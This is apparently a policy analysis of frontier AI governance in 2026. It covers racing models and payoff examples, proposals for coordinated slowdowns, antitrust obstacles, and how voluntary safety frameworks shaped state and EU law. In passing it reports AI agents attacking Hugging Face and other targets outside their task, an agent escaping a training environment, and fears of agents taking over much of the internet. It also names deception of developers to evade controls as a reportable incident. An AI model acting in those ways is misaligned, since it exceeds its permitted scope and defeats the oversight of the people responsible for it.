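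Bak-Coleman shows that the groups are closely connected, but not that any of them softened a finding. Former employees can also be a company's best-informed opponents, and Hedley helped organise the 2025 letter against OpenAI's restructuring. A more plausible worry is that people with the same background and funders will ask the same questions. They might examine a risk report rigorously without asking whether the company should be building the model at all.

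Trust in an evaluator matters more when nobody else can check its work. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic why it had redacted METR's report on the company's research speed. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, declined to give the committee the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". For now, even a parliamentary committee has to trust METR's findings without being able to check them. The Future of Life Institute has begun to ask companies about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator, which will at least make conflicts of interest easier to find.

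### Which actions changed company behaviour

The clearest changes followed the exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements, the letter about its nonprofit, the Google employees' protest and the complaints about GPT-4o. In each case people made a specific demand that the company could meet quickly, and they had the support of someone the company could not easily ignore, such as its staff, customers or an attorney general. The Index, Coxon's resignation and the campaign over Gemini's model card may have contributed to changes that also had other causes. The 2023 pause letter and the MisAnthropic Statement have so far attracted attention but led to no visible change at the companies they criticised.

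None of the successful campaigns stopped a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model. Giving up a model is much more expensive than making the concessions those campaigns won, and a company that does it alone may just lose ground to its rivals.

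## Agreements among companies to slow down

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind. But each company could then gain by secretly speeding up again. A government could discourage this with fines. Whether rivals can hold each other to an agreement without a government depends on how dangerous the race is, how much winning is worth, and how well each company can see what the others are doing.

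### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of race as several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (disaster is certain) to 1 (disaster is impossible). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and only the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster.

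The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own. At 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If every team knows how skilled the others are, the leader's choice, up to the maximum of 1, is:

safety = lead ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

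Extra rivals can make the race more dangerous, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, partly because they tend to shrink the lead. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A leader that knows it is barely ahead will give up almost all its safety precautions to stay there, while a team that does not know its position has less reason to cut so many. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so this result does not show that secrecy would help one. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to know what the others are doing, which is different from knowing how capable they are.

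### A two-company example

Suppose two companies can each go slowly or race. Winning alone is worth 10 to a company, sharing the market is worth 5 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe costs each of them 100. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both go slowly, 6% if one races and 10% if both do. The expected values are:

- **Both go slowly:** (0.98 × 5) − (0.02 × 100) = 2.9 each
- **One races:** (0.94 × 10) − (0.06 × 100) = 3.4 for the racer, and (0.94 × 0) − (0.06 × 100) = −6 for its rival
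- **Both race:** (0.90 × 5) − (0.10 × 100) = −5.5 each

If its rival goes slowly, a company gets 3.4 by racing and 2.9 by going slowly. If its rival races, the company gets −5.5 by racing and −6 by going slowly. Racing is better by 0.5 in both cases, so both companies race and each ends up 8.4 worse off than if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An expected penalty of more than 0.5 for racing would reverse the result. If an inspector detects racing with probability *q* and the penalty is *f*, the agreement holds only if:

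*q* × *f* > 0.5

The penalty must be greater than 1 if the chance of detection is 50%, and greater than 5 if it is 10%. A penalty of 5 equals a company's whole share of the market.

### When restraint needs no penalty

The result depends on the numbers, and small changes can make restraint worthwhile without any penalty.

| Assumption | If the rival goes slowly: hold back or race | If the rival races: hold back or race | Result |
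|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.9 or 3.4 | −6 or −5.5 | Both race |
| Each racer adds 5 percentage points of risk, not 4 | 2.9 or 2.3 | −7 or −7.6 | Both go slowly |
| Winning alone is worth 9, not 10 | 2.9 or 2.5 | −6 or −5.5 | Both go slowly if each trusts the other |
| The winner gives 1 of its 10 to the loser | 2.9 or 2.5 | −5.1 or −5.5 | Both go slowly |

Restraint is the better choice if each company that races adds more than about 4.5 percentage points of risk. A difference of half a point can therefore change which choice is better, but nobody can estimate the risk nearly that precisely. A company that is slightly more optimistic about the risk than its rivals may race when they would not.

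If winning is worth only 9, each company prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. The companies then need a way to check on each other, but they don't need a penalty. Sharing the prize works even better because it reduces what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. However, the loser would need a contract it could enforce against the most powerful company in the world.

Repetition can also encourage restraint. Suppose the companies play many rounds, and if one races, the other races in every later round. Racing raises a company's payoff by 0.5 now and lowers it by 8.4 in each later round, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above roughly 6%. This fails if the companies know which round is the last, if nobody notices the racing, or if the winner of one round gets so far ahead that its rival cannot respond. AI that improves itself quickly would make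 such a lead more likely.

### What the companies proposed in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic had published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement that raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown. The company argued that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It planned to spend the following months working out with governments, researchers and rivals whether this was feasible.

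On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

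Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

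Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX supported the essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. By that standard, even the slow companies in the example, which run a 2% risk, should not go ahead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman also said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

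Amodei and Altman both published more detailed proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and capability thresholds that a company may pass only if its safety has kept up. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

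Anthropic also took several steps on its own, which Parekh lists:

- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable.
- It delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.
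- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait. If a company trained a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models.

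OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI does not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

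Both companies have accepted some delay. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and says this had "a real competitive cost". Amodei notes that six weeks is a long time when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But each company acted on its own, and Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments that it may not continue. These decisions show that a developer can accept a delay of weeks, but not that rivals would keep to an agreement that delayed them by months.

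#### Limiting the computing power used for research

Some proposals would limit how much of its computing power a company may use for AI research and development. Serving customers earns money but does little to improve the next model, so a cap on computing power for research and development could slow progress without taking existing products away. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such limits for American developers, and a California bill would let the state set similar ones.

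A cap on the share of computing power a company may use for research becomes weaker as the company's total computing power grows. If a company had to cut that share from 60% to 20%, the computing power it used for research would fall by two thirds. But if its total then tripled, the amount used for research would return to its original level. A lasting limit would have to cap the absolute amount or lower the permitted share over time.

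The AI Futures Project also considers limiting each company's level of risk directly. Developers would then have a reason to use safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient. The project thinks a well-run version would be ideal, but risk assessments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could more easily get them wrong or abuse them.

The Institute for Progress prefers a conditional approach that would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to new applications, model safety or making society more resilient. This approach avoids delays before the danger appears, but it depends on someone recognising the danger in time.

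### The case against slowing down

The strongest reason not to slow down is that delay also harms people. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to many deaths. A small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill billions could still outweigh those deaths, but the comparison depends on a probability that nobody knows.

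Other critics doubt that there is much reason to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he saw no real cause for concern, because the growing amount of code that AI writes shows only that it is helpful. He said this before AI agents' intrusions became public in July and Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to advance.

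A slowdown could also postpone progress without preventing a dangerous jump later. If companies keep buying chips and collecting ideas during a pause, they can train a much larger model as soon as it ends. The extra time is useful only if safety research advances. Amodei makes a similar point about the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023. He thinks models at that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

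The developers may also be the wrong people to choose the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown, and a slowdown that holds every company in place benefits the leader. Karpf does agree with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so this is mainly an argument for someone else to set the limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries instead that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

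### Checking that rivals keep their word

Large training runs are the easiest activity to check, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. An inspector could compare a data centre's power use and chip records with what the company had declared. A rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait is much harder to check, because the company may still use its new model for safety research, and the same experiment can teach it how to make a model both safer and more capable. Somebody who understands the research would have to read the records and judge what the work was for.

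Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement. If the same organisation had staff inside every developer, it could tell each company whether the others were complying without revealing how their models worked. Companies would then learn about their rivals' conduct but little about their abilities, a combination that *Racing to the Precipice* suggests is safer. Any company could still withdraw access, but that would at least warn the others if they had all agreed in advance to treat withdrawal as a breach.

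OpenAI wants developers to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power and leaves little room for opinion. But a model can become more useful without a change in perplexity, by reasoning for longer, using tools or working in a team. A company could also cheat by training on the test text, so an outsider would have to keep the text secret.

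OpenAI has already published its own scores. Under a working agreement, common scores would show everyone when a threshold was near. But if there were no working agreement, each company would learn from the scores how close its rivals were, and that kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Detection also has to be fast. In the two-company example, the cheater's payoff falls by 8.4 if the rival starts racing too. If that is the only penalty, a detection probability of about 6% is enough to deter cheating, assuming the rival finds out while it can still catch up.

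### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between two companies to slow down does little if a third does not. The two would lose their lead, and the risk from the third would remain. Developers of open-weight models are especially hard to include, because others can build on those models without joining the agreement.

China is the largest gap in these agreements. Amodei believes American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year slowdown could erase that lead if China did not slow down too. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead, but these could make China less willing to cooperate. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a much weaker measure than a limit on development.

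The Council on Foreign Relations compares Anthropic's idea to arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down. The AI Futures Project considers a slowdown among American companies quite valuable despite the Chinese threat, and would move to an international agreement as early as possible. The project's position is more convincing for delays of weeks or a few months, which the American lead is long enough to absorb. Longer delays would require an agreement with China that only governments can negotiate.

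### What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. An agreement to delay model releases or do less research looks very much like that. Soon after Anthropic's June essay, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

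The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private suit can owe the plaintiffs three times their damages.

Safety is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could argue that their case is different because a catastrophe would destroy the market too, but they would be taking a large legal risk.

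European Union law is even more explicit. Its treaty bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers would differ in holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one. The treaty exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. A short, narrow delay might meet these conditions, but the developers would have to prove that it did.

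| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One company decides alone to slow down | Lawful | Lawful |
| Rivals share threats and safety methods, but not prices or product plans | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Rivals write common safety tests | Usually lawful if the process is fair and does not exclude competitors | Usually lawful if the process is open and companies may decline to use the tests |
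| Rivals agree to delay models or limit research | High risk | High risk unless the agreement meets the treaty's conditions |
| A law requires all of them to wait | Lawful | Lawful |

Anthropic and OpenAI can each announce a delay, even on the same day, as long as they decide separately. A private promise to slow down if a rival does the same is much riskier, because it could be an offer to make an illegal agreement. This is a problem for AI safety because conditional promises are the kind most likely to work in a race.

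Competing companies can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like this one leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These routes suit shared tests and warnings better than a joint delay.

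Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to "mediate or at least enable" safety cooperation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). In July the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). That exemption would not cover an agreement to slow down. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

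AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose ways to hold safety talks without an exemption. Lawyers and economists outside the industry also disagree about whether existing law is enough or developers need special protection, a question the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors.

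Neither the US government nor the European Union appears to have granted an antitrust exemption by early December. Their refusals reflect a reasonable suspicion that a broad exemption could let the leading companies divide the market while claiming to protect the public. A narrower exemption could require the companies to publish their agreement and let a public agency approve it and end it after a fixed period. But an agency with those powers would already be doing much of a regulator's job, so the agreement would still depend on government.

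## How voluntary measures lead to law or delay it

Developers need legal permission to slow down together. Lawmakers, in turn, took much of the content of the first American and European rules on catastrophic AI risk from policies that companies had already written for themselves. Such policies can also delay or prevent a law by persuading voters and legislators that it is unnecessary.

### Company practice becomes law

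In September 2025, two years after Anthropic adopted the first safety framework, California made frameworks compulsory for large developers. The legislature acknowledged where it got the idea in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that some were not reporting enough to protect the public.

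The law copies the usual steps of a framework. A large developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, reviews them before release, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The developer decides where the thresholds should be and how strong the safeguards must be, but the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. By the four-question test, this is a hybrid measure, because the developer writes much of the rule and a public official enforces it.

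California also added duties that no company had fully accepted on its own. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban fills a gap in consumer-protection law because it applies without proof that the statement mattered to a customer.

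The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds, because most kinds of incident it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Even this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The intrusions of summer 2026, which happened during testing and injured nobody, would probably not have qualified. A California State Assembly analysis shows that, late in the bill's progress, legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

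A company that can be sued for breaking its promises also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law allowed this because it does not require developers to promise to pause, and they may change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

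#### How the rules compare

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it copied | Safety frameworks and model reports | The same, largely in California's words | The same, plus outside audits | Safety frameworks with capability tiers |
| What it added | Incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state office that developers pay for | A compulsory audit every year | Incident reports within days; clear responsibility for risk inside the company |
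| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, released or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
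| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The penalties in Europe and California differ far more than the duties. For a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale.

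#### New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and that the resulting compromise dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

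The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. California's modest law had become a reason to weaken New York's stronger one, though New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave the new office power to make further rules.

#### Illinois and the outside audit

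Outside audits took longer to become law. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement, but legislators in both states removed it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois adopted an audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026.

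The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors more security than they have under voluntary arrangements:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor must be able to see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that it reads them on site and takes no copies.
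- The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions.

The Illinois General Assembly also made skipping the audit a violation in its own right.

In another respect, the compulsory audit is weaker than METR's voluntary reviews. METR asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about risk. An Illinois auditor must determine whether the developer complied with the law, which mostly requires having a framework and following it, so a developer with a poor framework could pass. The developer also still chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

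#### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter calls for each developer to write a framework with tiers of risk based on what its models can do. Zhang and colleagues explain that at least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has, and that the developer must estimate when it will reach that tier. These estimates give the authorities time to prepare, which few company frameworks had tried to provide. A developer has two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious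 cybersecurity breach.

Other additions require developers to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces these measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. They address a weakness that SaferAI found in most company frameworks.

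Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A signatory can show that it meets its legal duties by following the code. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so it has less certainty that the regulator will accept its case. Signing does not prevent an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and still had to answer the Commission's questions about their agents' intrusions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first test of the rules.

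The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign any of the code. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. TechInformed reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was among the early signatories.

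The code has already changed some company policies. For example, OpenAI dropped harmful manipulation from its main framework but took it up again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* because the code covers it. Developers wrote the first frameworks, lawmakers copied them, and developers then revised their policies to fit the resulting rules.

#### How far the copying may spread

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that similar laws in three large states now amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Another law firm's analysis, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), instead describes a growing patchwork of state laws, and notes that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. According to Capitol News Illinois, Governor Pritzker said at the signing that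 Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

Voluntary frameworks could also become law in China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can halt development or release. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory, arguing that they would fit the country's existing system for emergencies such as earthquakes and epidemics.

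In all these cases, voluntary practice showed lawmakers that a duty was workable, but it also seems to have limited what they asked for. California and New York kept the provisions that resembled what leading companies already did, and dropped or weakened most of those that went further. SB 53's maximum fine, for example, fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed with Anthropic's support. Legislators who wait for companies to develop a practice may therefore get a law sooner, but it will mostly affect companies that had not already adopted the practice.

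### The threat of law produces private measures

Companies and professions sometimes regulate themselves because they expect someone else to do it if they don't. The best-known example comes from biology. By the early 1970s, scientists could splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

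In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and researchers appear to have complied. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter physical and biological barriers for potentially more dangerous experiments. Some well-known scientists objected, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

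Many people at the meeting wanted to set the rules before outsiders did. Lawyers there warned them that they could face lawsuits and workplace-safety rules if something went wrong. Outsiders did intervene in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, temporarily stopped some of the research.

The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for funding in 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Members of Congress then proposed more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. Asilomar led quickly to government rules, and it probably helped scientists avoid a statute that would also have covered private companies.

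Self-governance was much less successful in nanotechnology, which uses particles and structures measured in billionths of a metre. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to report voluntarily on the nanoscale materials they made. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported, and only four companies had agreed to a more detailed programme. The agency estimated that about 90% of the materials likely to be on sale were missing from the reports. It did not make reporting compulsory until 2017, so companies that ignored the invitation faced no penalty for more than eight years.

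The contrast suggests that a threat of law works when legislation seems close. But Asilomar had other advantages. The danger was easy to imagine, the field was small, respected scientists led the effort, and a single funder could punish people who broke the rules. Nanotechnology had many producers in unrelated industries and no vivid example of harm. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much the threat of law contributed.

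Voluntary restraint does not always require a threat of regulation. In 1939 and 1940, although no government was about to censor them, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold research on nuclear chain reactions for fear of helping Nazi Germany build a bomb.

Government rules can also be weaker than the private rules that preceded them. Makers of synthetic DNA agreed in 2009 to screen orders for dangerous sequences, partly because they expected regulation and partly because large pharmaceutical customers wanted screening. Four companies then controlled about 80% of the market, which made agreement easier. The US government issued its own guidance the next year, and it was less strict than the industry's standards.

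Frontier AI resembles biology in 1975 more than nanotechnology in 2008, because it has few leading developers and has recently had a series of alarming incidents. The threat of law has had a mixed effect on these developers. Several companies updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept planning their standards authority after the White House's draft order for a regulator stalled. They may have expected the threat to return or wanted common standards anyway.

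### Private measures weaken the demand for law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains how self-regulation can prevent a law. Citizens who want stricter rules have to organise, inform themselves and lobby, which takes time and money. If companies improve their conduct first, a law would achieve less, and citizens may decide that it is no longer worth campaigning for.

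Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns, wins and ends up with:

10 − 4 = 6

If a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost the public 4, the public would gain 6 overall. If companies first adopt measures worth slightly more than 6, the law would add slightly less than 4, and the campaign would cost more than it gained. The public ends up slightly better off than it would have been with the law, and the companies avoid the stricter rules. Maxwell and colleagues showed that self-regulation of this kind can benefit both sides, so it is not necessarily a trick.

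This good result requires the public to know what the measures are worth. If the public thinks they are worth 6 when they are worth 2, it gives up a law that would have left it with 6. Outsiders could measure a factory's emissions, but they probably can't measure how well a developer controls its models.

The model also predicts that companies will offer less where a law is hard to obtain. If a campaign costs 9 instead of 4, measures worth just over 1 are enough to prevent it.

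To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues compared toxic emissions across American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They used membership of conservation groups as a sign of how easily citizens could organise. Emissions fell faster in states with higher membership, as the theory predicts. But companies in those states may also have been responding to customers or lawsuits, and the result does not show that lower emissions prevented any laws.

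Experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. People may act differently in a real political fight than their answers in an experiment suggest, but the officials surveyed do help to make the rules.

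#### Whether the United States fits the theory

The White House accord of September 2026 looks as if it could forestall a law. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with Europe's approach. Mark Zuckerberg helped shape the text, and it has no penalties. The theory predicts this when the president opposes legislation, because companies then have little to fear from Congress.

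Other facts fit less well with the idea that the companies signed the accord to avoid regulation. The administration opposed federal rules before the companies signed anything, so the lack of a law may have led to the accord rather than the reverse. Three of the signatories had wanted federal oversight of their standards body, and Anthropic has since proposed a law that would limit its own research. Companies trying only to avoid regulation would have little reason to support such measures, though a company might also support a moderate law to avoid a harsher one.

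The accord has not ended the demand for law either. California recommended tougher rules seven weeks later, and members of the House released a revised plan for a federal AI office in November. Hadfield and Freedman point to a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The accord could still matter in the Senate, where a single member can cite it as a reason to object.

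The accord allows for a different outcome, since it states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, as happened with safety frameworks. But it sets no date for that decision and names no event that would prompt it, so the statement commits the signatories to nothing. The deadlines for hiring auditors and forming board committees may matter more. If the companies meet them, legislators will find it easier to require the same of other companies, as Illinois did with audits.

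#### Britain puts international principles first

Britain has delayed a law for a different reason. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

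The British government itself chose to seek a G20 agreement before passing a law, so this is not a case of companies forestalling regulation. Its argument is reasonable, since a British law could do little about models trained in California or Hangzhou. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which will find it hard to agree on anything strict. Waiting for them could leave Britain without a treaty or a law. Parliament could pass a basic law on incident reporting and independent testing while the talks continue, which would give Britain a working example to offer the other members.

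#### How much AI governance can be enforced

If voluntary documents do crowd out law, one would expect to find many documents and few enforceable rules. An analyst looked for this pattern in early 2026 by scoring 21 prominent documents against 29 kinds of risk. They included the EU AI Act, the American risk-management framework, the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The scale had four points:

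- 0 if the document ignores the risk
- 1 if it mentions the risk
- 2 if it contains some provisions to reduce the risk
- 3 if it also provides for enforcement

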